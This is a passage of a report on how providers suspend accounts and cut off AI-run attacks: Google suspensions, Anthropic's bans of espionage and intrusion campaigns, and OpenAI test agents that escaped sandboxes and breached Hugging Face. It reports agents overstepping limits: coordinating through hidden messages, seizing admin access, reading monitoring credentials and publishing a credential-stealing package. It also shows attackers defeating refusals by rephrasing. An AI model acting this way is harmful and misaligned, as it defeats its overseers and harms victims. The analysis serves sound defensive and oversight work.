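Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, so it flags 99 malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. If the provider automatically suspends every account it flags, only about 9% of the suspended accounts are malicious.

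The figures are invented, but they show how Google can be right that mistakes are extremely rare even if most suspended customers are innocent. In the example, 999 of every 1,000 innocent customers are never suspended, but innocent customers outnumber malicious ones by so much that the remaining one in 1,000 make up most of the suspensions. If the provider cut false alarms by 90%, it would still suspend about one innocent customer for each malicious one.

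An employee could check each flagged account before the provider suspends it. If the employee correctly judged 95% of each group, the provider would suspend 94 malicious and 50 innocent customers. But at half an hour per account, the checks would take about 550 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of full-time work, and malicious accounts would keep running until the employee reached them.

It makes sense to spend those hours on established customers first, because an alarm is much weaker evidence against them than against new customers. Suppose 100,000 of the accounts are new, including 90 of the 100 malicious ones. With the same detector, about 47% of the flagged new accounts are malicious. Among the 900,000 established accounts, the detector flags about ten malicious customers and 900 innocent ones, so only about 1% of those alarms are correct.

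Half an hour of an employee's time is also easier to justify for a large customer. It may cost more than the provider earns from a hobbyist in a month, but it is trivial compared with the $2 million a month that Railway says it spends. A mistake about a large customer can cut off thousands of other people who depend on it.

### Google's promises after 2018

Google adopted a similar policy after a mistake in June 2018. Suspecting fraud, it cut off service to a company that used Google Cloud to monitor wind turbines and solar plants in eight countries. Google demanded a photo of the payment card and the cardholder's identification, and threatened to delete the project after three days. It later said the deadline was an error and should have been 30 days.

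In July, Google promised to stop automatically suspending established customers for suspected fraud if they paid offline, such as by invoice. 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support* reported that established customers who paid online would get a delay before suspension, and that a second employee would review everyone else's case. Tech Monitor reported that the delay would be five days and that Google would notify these customers of the problem in advance.

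A Google manager defended the difference in the discussion Harrison had started. He said Google was more likely to suspend new accounts because most violations came from them, and that it held itself to a higher standard with customers it knew. He also wrote that "Suspensions receive human review", which would mean a person had reviewed Harrison's.

The delay costs money when a thief has taken over an established account. Thieves ran up $14,000 in charges in one day on the small agency's AWS account described earlier, and at that rate five days would cost $70,000. A provider could reduce this risk by blocking only new machines while an employee investigates, but that would not stop programs already running.

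### Did large customers get better treatment?

The cases fit the theory only partly. Railway was the kind of customer whose suspension a person should have decided, yet Google suspended it automatically. The 2018 promise may not have applied, because it concerned suspected fraud and Google seems to have been looking for cryptocurrency mining. Even so, protecting large customers from one type of automatic suspension does little good if another type can still shut them down.

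| Customer | How Google decided to suspend | Time until Google restored access |
|---|---|---|
| Railway, 2026: $2 million a month | Automatically | 9 to 19 minutes, followed by an eight-hour outage |
| Wind and solar monitoring company, 2018 | Human review after an automatic alarm | Less than an hour |
| SSLMate, third suspension, 2025 | Not disclosed | About three days |
| Small organization testing OpenClaw, 2026 | Not disclosed | More than six days |
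| Harrison, 2019: hobbyist | Human review, according to Google's general statement | About two days, four times |

A customer's size seems to have affected how quickly it regained access more than whether it was suspended. Railway could call an account manager and had access again within minutes, while the small organization's paid support could only refer it to the appeals process. The monitoring company also recovered quickly. These are only five cases, though, and customers with unusually bad experiences are more likely to write about them.

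Human review did not reliably prevent mistakes. In 2018, an employee examined the monitoring company's account before Google suspended it, according to Computer Business Review's *Google Cloud Pledges Sweeping Review of User Suspension Processes*. An employee who sees only the signals that triggered the alarm may agree with the software. The review would help more if the employee also called the customer.

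Microsoft's lawyers spent weeks on the decision about Unit 8200, a single customer, and an executive informed the ministry before the public announcement. Compared with an automatic suspension, this process reduced the risk of cutting off the wrong services but gave the unit time to move its data.

Public attention sometimes helped customers more than the formal appeal did. Ayer regained access after his post became popular. In November 2026, Google restored the personal account of a support engineer at Railway within hours of his complaint on X, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Calls Google Account Suspensions a 'Four-Alarm Fire'* (2026). He suspected that he had triggered the suspension by activating a free trial on a long-inactive account.

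Google admitted that its automatic security system had made a mistake. ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to let more people restore their accounts in seconds by entering a code from a text message. If Google extended this to its cloud customers, it could resolve many suspected hijackings without involving an employee. It would be much less useful against a criminal who had opened the account himself, because he could enter the code too.

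## Model companies closing the accounts behind AI-run attacks

A model company can interrupt an AI-run attack by closing the attacker's account, because the attacker's control program then gets no further commands from the model.

Anthropic has published a detailed analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It closed more accounts in that period but analyzed only those it knew enough about. It found the 832 through automatic checks and staff investigations.

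### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a programming tool that lets its Claude models write code and run commands. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic named GTG-1002, was using the tool to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

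The group's operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their control program divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a server or trying a password, that looked legitimate on their own. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The estimate is based on the pace and volume of the requests, which at times reached several operations per second, too fast for a person. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

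Those percentages may understate the importance of GTG-1002's operators, because they decided what data to steal and when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. They also had to check Claude's work, since it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, acted without a human attacker in July 2026.

### Ten days of investigation

Anthropic spent the ten days after it noticed the activity working out how far it extended. It closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organizations and shared information with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data involved.

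Anthropic does not say when the attacks began, how many accounts it closed, or when it closed the first and last of them. Readers therefore cannot calculate how quickly it acted. The ten days start at detection and cover the whole investigation, so some accounts may have lasted only hours after Anthropic noticed them.

Anthropic says that the operators' cover story delayed detection long enough for them to launch the campaign, but that their sustained activity eventually exposed them.

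Closing the accounts did not remove the group from networks it had already entered. In one case, Claude created a backdoor account, a login that lets an intruder return later. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams, which could use it without Claude. The victims had to shut out these intruders themselves, so they needed Anthropic's warnings as well as its bans.

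### Criticism of the evidence

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* includes no network addresses, domain names, file fingerprints or logs. *Anthropic's AI attack story the big lie*, an openly hostile article on the website Stork.AI, criticizes Anthropic for not publishing this technical evidence.

Security teams use such details to check whether the same attackers have been in their own systems. A cloud company could also have searched its records for the group's servers and suspended any it found. Anthropic says it notified industry partners and shared information with affected organizations, so some companies may have received these details privately.

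Without the evidence, outsiders have to trust Anthropic about the Chinese government's role and the 80–90% estimate. Anthropic does not explain what it counted as a unit of "tactical work", and only it has the full record of requests.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the criticism directly, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the following September, includes attackers' addresses and domains for several newer cases.

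### The Mexican government intrusions

An outside company, the Israeli startup Gambit Security, discovered that hackers had used Claude against the Mexican government. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* reports that a small group used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The stolen data included tax and vehicle records.

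The first news reports gave a shorter period. In *Claude*, an article for the German technology site Heise, Knobloch wrote that the activity began in December and lasted about a month. Trend Micro, a security firm, found an exposed server used in what may be the same campaign. It says that campaign began in late 2025 and mainly targeted government bodies in Latin America. This is consistent with a December start but does not show how long the attackers were active.

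Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's claims, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The bans took place by 25 February, when the article appeared, but it gives no exact date. The attackers may have had access to Claude for more than two months, though Anthropic could have closed some accounts earlier.

Claude had refused some of the hacker's requests. An Anthropic representative said he kept trying until he got past the model's safeguards, and that Claude occasionally refused even after the attacks had begun. A customer can rephrase a refused request and try again. Anthropic could close any account after a set number of refusals, but that would also lock out security professionals who test networks with the owners' permission.

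OpenAI also banned the attackers' accounts and thanked Gambit for contacting it. According to ThePrint, OpenAI told reporters that its tools had refused to help. That is hard to reconcile with Gambit's finding that the group used GPT-4.1. Perhaps the model refused the openly malicious requests and answered others that seemed harmless.

The bans may not have stopped the group for long. Unit 42 linked the campaign to a break-in at a Mexican transport organization in April 2026, but does not say outright that the same people were responsible. The attackers' server ran NextChat, an open-source chat page that can connect to many models, and Unit 42 believes they were still relying on commercial ones. They could have opened new accounts or switched to another company.

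That server had the same network address in April and June. If the attackers were renting it, the hosting company had apparently not suspended them in those two months.

### What a model company can see

A general cloud provider sees much less of an attacker's purpose than a model company does. One French-speaking criminal used ten AWS machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys that programmers had left inside. From its traffic records, AWS could probably see only that ten machines were downloading many files, which a legitimate research project might also do. Anthropic could connect the downloads to the break-ins that followed because the criminal was using Claude.

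A model company may also see who the victims are, because the control program sends the model whatever it finds on their machines. That helps the company warn them. A cloud provider would have to identify the victims from the addresses that the attacker's rented machine contacts, and the attacker can hide those by sending traffic through another server.

Individual requests can still be misleading. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic had to look at the whole operation to recognize the fraud, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and didn't show that the studio was charging people who thought they were talking to a human.

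Some customers use services with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their requests or the replies. Investigators who become suspicious later have little to read. One research platform used such a service to hide its users' requests from Anthropic.

Stolen keys are another difficulty, because the attacker's requests arrive under a legitimate customer's name. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media and related organizations, and got into at least 14 of the 42 targets Anthropic counted. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, which the activist rotated so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

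Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used another company's key for about three weeks. As with stolen AWS keys, cancelling the key would harm the victim less than closing its whole account, but someone first has to notice that an outsider is using it.

| Case | First known alarm | Known duration | When the company acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic's monitoring | Start not disclosed | During the ten days after detection |
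| Mexican government, 2025–26 | Gambit Security | About one month, or two and a half | By 25 February 2026 |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Not disclosed | About three weeks on one stolen key | Date not disclosed |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | Not disclosed | One month on stolen keys | Date not disclosed |

### Whether to watch or close

A company that finds an attacker's account can close it immediately or leave it open to learn more. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists banning after detection, investigation and attribution. Anthropic does not always follow this order, and it closed some of GTG-1002's accounts while it was still looking for others.

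Watching an account helps investigators find the attacker's other accounts. If the company closes only that account, the attacker learns it was noticed and can move to another. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it says the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind such accounts instead of banning them one by one.

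The danger is that the attacks continue while investigators watch. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. At that speed, an attacker could break into dozens of organizations in ten days.

The company can reduce this risk by blocking dangerous requests while leaving the account open. In May 2026, an automatic filter stopped Claude from helping to write a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The request came through an online platform for life scientists. Anthropic continued to investigate. Because the filter had blocked all the exchanges about the application, leaving the account open at that stage gave the user little dangerous help.

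When the investigation ended that month, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the platform's location. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, he was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities, and he had the platform send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse.

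This was a research service, not a cyberattack, but an attacker could return the same way. Watching an account is therefore easiest to justify when the company can block the harmful requests or the attacker is still preparing. Once someone is breaking into a hospital, an extra day of evidence is unlikely to justify leaving the account open.

### Models on the attacker's own machines

A ban does not stop an attacker who downloads a freely available model and runs it on his own GPUs, because he needs no account with the developer. The developer does not receive his requests, so it cannot refuse them, and it cannot delete his copy.

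Anthropic found that a China-based researcher had used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets and planning how to jam them, and had connected the software to another model on an internal network. Anthropic banned the linked accounts, but the bans could not turn off the other model.

Attackers can also download a ready-made control program. Several of the groups Anthropic investigated used PentAGI, a public program that directs AI agents through a break-in, or similar software. If the program works with several models, an attacker who loses one account may only have to change a setting to switch to another model.

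If the attacker rents the GPUs, the rental firm can still turn them off. No compute provider can stop a model running on the attacker's own GPUs, though hosting companies can suspend the relay servers it works through and victims can block its traffic.

Attackers work hard to get the best commercial models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude. He failed, though he had earlier stolen working keys from another AI vendor. A ban is a loss for an attacker like him as long as the models he can download are less capable than the commercial ones.

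## OpenAI's agents on other companies' servers, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not intended. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires an agent to write working attacks on known software flaws, and they looked for the solutions on Hugging Face's servers.

The model ran on infrastructure that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI was the model host. The agents also used two relay hosts: Modal, the sandbox service, and a company that stores software for developers, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1" in its technical report. OpenAI could stop the model, the relay hosts could close the accounts the agents were using, and Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems. All times for the July incident are in UTC.

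### OpenAI

The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to limit their access to the internet. They could install software through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for them, and they used it to escape the sandboxes.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get online through Artifactory; began leaving each other messages there | No response reported |
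| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory; scanned the research network | Received an alert on 27 June, investigated and let the test run continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests |
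| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No response reported |
| 9–13 July | Used other companies' services and broke into Hugging Face | No response reported |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Received an alert at 12:03; began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | – | Blocked ExploitGym completely; found the connection to Hugging Face |
| 23 July | – | Staff reported all workloads of the model family shut down |
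| 25 July | – | Stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | – | Shut down one more version it had found |

The trouble began in May with tasks the agents could not complete. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, but found it could save files there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own.

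These agents were in training, and OpenAI later found that the training had sometimes rewarded them for exploiting their surroundings. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was trained in the same environment. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of that model's training to 11 June, when the earlier agents' messages were still in Artifactory.

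OpenAI had a clear opportunity to intervene on 27 June, when a security tool flagged a scan of the research network. OpenAI's staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

OpenAI does not explain that advice. Network scans are common in hacking tests, so the staff may have thought the agents were doing their task. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented it, because OpenAI could have started another run with the same model and weaknesses in Artifactory.

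OpenAI intervened more forcefully after the outage on 4 July. Its staff found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory, and they closed the route the agents had used. However, its incident managers did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

OpenAI did not begin stopping the test until more than 11 days later. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, not their attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, the company might have taken longer to notice them.

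The agents kept working during the five and a half hours between that alert and the first shutdowns. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. They took full control of one of the underlying machines and created an administrator account, which OpenAI's staff deleted eight hours later. On 20 July, the staff removed another 22 administrator accounts that the model had created.

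OpenAI had no simple way to stop every run of a test at once, and is now building one. It has also introduced a stricter rule for serious alerts. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the staff who investigated the scan on 27 June would probably have needed a good reason to let the run continue.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning. It claims the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this reconstruction itself, after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had then stopped the test, which they did not do on 27 June.

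Some of the research infrastructure was in a public cloud, so a cloud provider may have been able to suspend part of it. OpenAI does not mention any cloud provider warning it or intervening. A suspension could have interrupted the agents, but it might also have stopped much ordinary research.

### Modal

The application the agents used on Modal belonged to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. Axios' *Scoop* first reported this, citing an unnamed source, and OpenAI later confirmed it. CyberGym was an unwitting victim. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that ExploitGym's maintainers had no role in running OpenAI's test.

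| Time | Agents' use of Modal | Reported action by Modal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 03:32 | Shared instructions for exploiting the customer's application | None |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Ran their first code there | None |
| 9 July, 20:16 | Gained full interactive control of the customer's container | None |
| 12 July, 09:50 | Began searching Hugging Face's stored datasets from it | None |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Connected it to Hugging Face's private network | None |
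| 13 July, 14:14 | Last agent action that Hugging Face recovered | None |
| 28 July | – | Confirmed publicly that the agents had used a customer's application |

Neither Modal's public statement nor OpenAI's report says whether Modal noticed the agents or suspended anything during the attack. Modal may have done either without announcing it, but there is no public evidence that it did. The agents were able to use the application for more than four days.

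Hugging Face dates the first recovered action in the campaign to 02:28 on 9 July, six hours before OpenAI says the agents first ran code on Modal. Hugging Face may have included failed attempts, or the two companies may have interpreted their logs differently.

Modal would have struggled to spot the agents from their code. The customer had built the application to run strangers' programs, and people working on a hacking test are likely to submit programs that attack software. The customer was also genuine, so checking its identity would not have exposed anyone suspicious.

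The network traffic was better evidence. The agents used the container to query other companies' services with exposed credentials, sent data through short-lived tunnels and posted results on public websites. On 12 July they connected the container to another company's private network. A code-testing application has little obvious reason to do these things, but Modal could have recognized them as unusual only if it knew what the application was for.

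Customers could have limited the danger with settings Modal already offered. Modal recommends that public applications require a login, accept connections only from approved addresses and have only the outgoing access they need. Sandboxes reject anonymous traffic by default. The CyberGym application ran without a login, and the agents could use it to contact many outside services.

If Modal had detected the traffic, it could have blocked the container's outgoing connections and left the evidence intact. Schneier uses Hugging Face's account to show that investigators recovered some of the agents' logs from the container while stopping the intrusion. It is unclear whether Modal or the customer helped them recover the logs.

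### Organization 1

The agents got into an account at Organization 1 with leaked credentials they found in a public archive of posts from Pastebin, a text-sharing website. They uploaded their first file 45 minutes after finding the credentials.

| Time | Agents' use of the account | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 18:14 | Found the leaked credentials | None |
| 9 July, 18:59 | Made their first upload | None |
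| 9–13 July | Stored credentials, attack tools and data from Hugging Face's systems | None |
| 13 July | Uploaded a package that they used to attack OpenAI's Artifactory | None |
| 19–20 July | – | OpenAI identified the account, preserved files from it and began a process to remove publicly accessible ones |

As with Modal, no published source establishes whether Organization 1 noticed the activity or suspended the account. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had affected Organization 1's systems beyond that account, and does not say whether Organization 1 later closed it.

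Organization 1 might have stopped this part of the attack by searching Pastebin archives for its customers' credentials and restricting any it found, much as AWS does with keys leaked on GitHub. This would not have required detecting any unusual uploads.

OpenAI said in July that four accounts on four services were involved, according to Axios. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, reports that the agents used one account to relay traffic and another for storage, but only looked at the other two. Hugging Face users' credentials were more important to the attack than these accounts.

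### Hugging Face

In May, two months before the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a Hugging Face user's credentials to create a small program on Spaces, the company's service for running applications, and relayed web requests through it. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting that activity to the break-in.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 May | OpenAI's agents began using Hugging Face users' accounts to probe its systems |
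| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server revealed internal information to the agents |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July | The agents gained administrator access across several groups of servers |
| 13 July, 00:50 | The agents downloaded private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face recovered no agent actions after this time |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
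| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they were investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role |

Outsiders discovered much of the May activity later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found two hijacked accounts that had sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Other researchers agreed that this looked like probing but found no evidence of a breach.

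Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack by catching the agents in May. That is possible, but OpenAI noticed some agents getting online that month and did not fix the underlying problem. OpenAI told Reuters that its report had already disclosed the 13 May event and that it had privately notified Hugging Face of the newly found activity.

In July, the break-in accelerated over a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions by the agents on Saturday 11 July, or more than five a minute, and 3,892 on Sunday. The agents went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

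Hugging Face probably cut off the agents around 14:14 on Monday, 57 and a half hours after its server first revealed internal information. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not give the exact time, but the company recovered no agent actions from after then. It closed the flaws the agents had used, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

An AI system helped detect the attack by finding a pattern in Hugging Face's security alerts. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches an employee within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests the weekend may have delayed its response, though Hugging Face does not say when its staff saw the first warning.

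Hugging Face cut off the agents a week before learning whose they were. By 16 July it had recognized them as AI agents, but it didn't know which model they used or who had started them. The public still didn't know the owner on 20 July, when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the break-in. Hugging Face didn't need this information to decide to shut the agents out, because it could already see that someone was using its credentials without permission.

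Hugging Face's response also helped OpenAI identify the agents. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation.

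Hugging Face may therefore have had a clue to who was hosting the model before OpenAI first contacted it on 17 July, though it is unclear when investigators found OpenAI's address or whether they recognized it. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI made contact. If the companies had compared their evidence that day, OpenAI might have stopped the test two days sooner.

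AI companies' safeguards made the investigation harder. Hugging Face tried to analyse the agents' commands with commercial AI models, but the companies' filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. This was a kind of false positive, since Hugging Face was investigating an attack. It switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, which it ran on its own machines.

### What closing the relay accounts would have done

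Suspending the agents' accounts at Modal and Organization 1 would not have stopped the model, because neither company ran it. The agents also had other ways to reach Hugging Face. On 12 July they downloaded a 731-megabyte file through the Modal container, and again a few hours later through OpenAI's own Artifactory.

The agents also sent requests through a service that takes screenshots of websites and another that programmers use to test web traffic. On Hugging Face itself, they left commands in a public dataset, which the servers they had broken into checked every five seconds. To close all these routes, several companies would have had to recognize the attack and act at about the same time.

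The agents could also tell one another about replacements for a closed application. Redwood Research, which investigated the attack with METR, another AI research organization, counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that shared credentials and techniques through messages in Artifactory. If Modal had closed the CyberGym application, an agent that found another open application could have posted instructions for the others.

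Still, an early suspension could have reduced the damage. The agents connected the Modal container to Hugging Face's private network at 22:59 on 12 July and used that connection to download source code less than two hours later. If Modal had isolated the container that afternoon, the agents would have needed another way into the network, and Hugging Face might have shut them out before they found one.

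Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents on 13 July, but this did not stop them from attacking OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, agents running a different model found tools that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI therefore had to remove those tools as well as stop the model that had mainly driven the attack.

### RubyGems

Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had misused RubyGems, a public library of packages (ready-made pieces of code) for the Ruby programming language. Nobody at RubyGems knew that the uploads came from OpenAI's agents.

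RubyGems stores packages, and a separate service, RubyDoc, automatically generates their documentation. The agents wrote packages that made RubyDoc's servers run the agents' code and fetch documents from British government websites, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. RubyDoc's servers therefore acted as the relay, and the packages controlling them came from RubyGems. The agents used this elaborate method to get documents that anyone could read in a browser.

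| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 May | Agents began uploading packages |
| 11 May | Mend.io, a security firm that supports RubyGems, flagged more than 120 malicious packages |
| 12 May | RubyGems announced that it had suspended new registrations |
| 13 May | RubyGems said it had blocked the accounts and removed more than 500 packages |
| 16 May | RubyGems reopened registrations |
| Until 18 June | Agents published another 88 packages |
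| 22 July | RubyGems published a fix for a flaw that agents had tried to use to steal users' keys |
| 11 September | Researchers publicly attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents |

RubyGems acted about a day after Mend.io flagged the packages, but a week after the first uploads. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l'attacco a RubyGems di maggio* reports that the agents had created many accounts by exploiting a weakness in email verification. Blocking individual accounts would not have stopped them from making new ones, so RubyGems suspended registration for everyone.

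This also kept out legitimate new users for four days, although existing users could still use the library. SecurityWeek reported that RubyGems planned to limit how quickly people could create accounts and add a filter for malicious traffic before reopening. The later uploads show that these measures did not keep out every agent.

Counts of the packages vary widely. RubyGems said on 13 May that it had removed more than 500, and later reports put the total uploaded above 2,000. Mend.io's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* describes tens of thousands. Mend.io sells the product that detected the packages, so its higher figure calls for some caution.

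RubyGems removed the packages because of what they did. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* quotes a board member of Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs RubyGems, describing a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign". RubyGems also called it a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to overwhelm its servers. In May, The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody knew who was responsible.

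The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, linked the agents to OpenAI four months later. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author. The agents also retrieved files the same way as OpenAI agents that had misused a German wiki, and 49 files were common to both groups.

OpenAI confirmed the finding and said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for harmless tasks. People in the RubyGems community had told the Nightingale Collective that OpenAI never informed them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, argued that OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its records or decided not to disclose it. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of the attack from the Nightingale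 Collective. Their account supports the first explanation.

The attempted key theft was more serious than the spam. On 12 May, agents tried to exploit a flaw that RubyGems did not discover until July. RubyGems reviewed its records and found no evidence that the theft succeeded, though the Nightingale Collective could not rule it out. Removing the packages and suspending registrations stopped most of the visible activity, but RubyGems took more than two months to fix the flaw.

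### PyPI

PyPI, the equivalent library for Python, was much faster to remove a malicious package published by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Anthropic was testing the model's hacking skills with a company called Irregular, and the model was supposed to attack a fictional target. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628*, the model published a real package that was available for about an hour.

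Mythos 5 needed an email address to open a PyPI account. Its first choice of email provider required a phone number, which the model could not get for free or find the money to buy. Willison (2026) writes that it eventually found another free provider that PyPI accepted. The phone requirement only delayed the model because other providers did not have one.

Automated scanners detected the package, and it was no longer available on PyPI after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installed Python packages to check them for malware, and the package sent that company's credentials back to the model. Nothing indicates that PyPI knew at the time that an AI model had written the package.

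An hour was fast even by PyPI's recent standards. In a 2026 attack through LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting programs to AI models, PyPI quarantined the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the malicious upload. The first of 13 user reports arrived after 79 minutes, and the quarantine followed 72 minutes later (PyPI, 2026; times are rounded).

| Case | Who detected it | From upload to removal or quarantine | Did the library know the source? |
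|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents on RubyGems | Mend.io and RubyGems | About a week from the first uploads to the main removal | No; researchers identified it four months later |
| Mythos 5 on PyPI | Automated scanners | About one hour | No indication that it did |
| LiteLLM attack on PyPI | Users | 2 hours 32 minutes | Not stated |

The harm a delay causes depends partly on how often people install the package. People installed LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute on average, and 40–50% of those installations fetched the newest version. At that rate, more than 100,000 installations could have fetched the malicious version before PyPI quarantined it. Mythos 5's package was new and obscure, so an hour online affected far fewer systems.

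Package libraries can often respond quickly because anyone can download a public package, inspect its code and report it, and the library can remove it without shutting down a customer's business. At Modal, outsiders could not see what was running inside the customer's container, and the company would have had to decide whether unusual traffic came from an attack or a security test.

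## Proposals for customer checks and required shutdown powers

US law generally leaves it to a provider like Modal to decide whether to investigate unusual traffic or suspend a customer. Four proposals since 2023 would turn parts of this optional power into a duty. The US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of the largest computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out a system of customer checks, which Heim and other researchers extended to monitoring and enforcement. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let the government order an AI company to shut down its own system.

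| Proposal | Who must comply | Who could order a shutdown | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule, January 2024 | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Commerce Department, for foreign customers only | Civil and criminal | Apparently still a proposal |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Operators of very large clusters | Not specified | $50,000 for a first violation, up to $10 million for related ones | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
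| Egan and Heim, 2023; Heim and colleagues, 2024 | Providers with enough chips to train the most advanced models | The provider or a regulator | No amounts proposed | Research proposal |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | AI companies with large revenue from a very expensive system | Secretary of Homeland Security | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | In a House committee in late November |

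### The Commerce Department's rule

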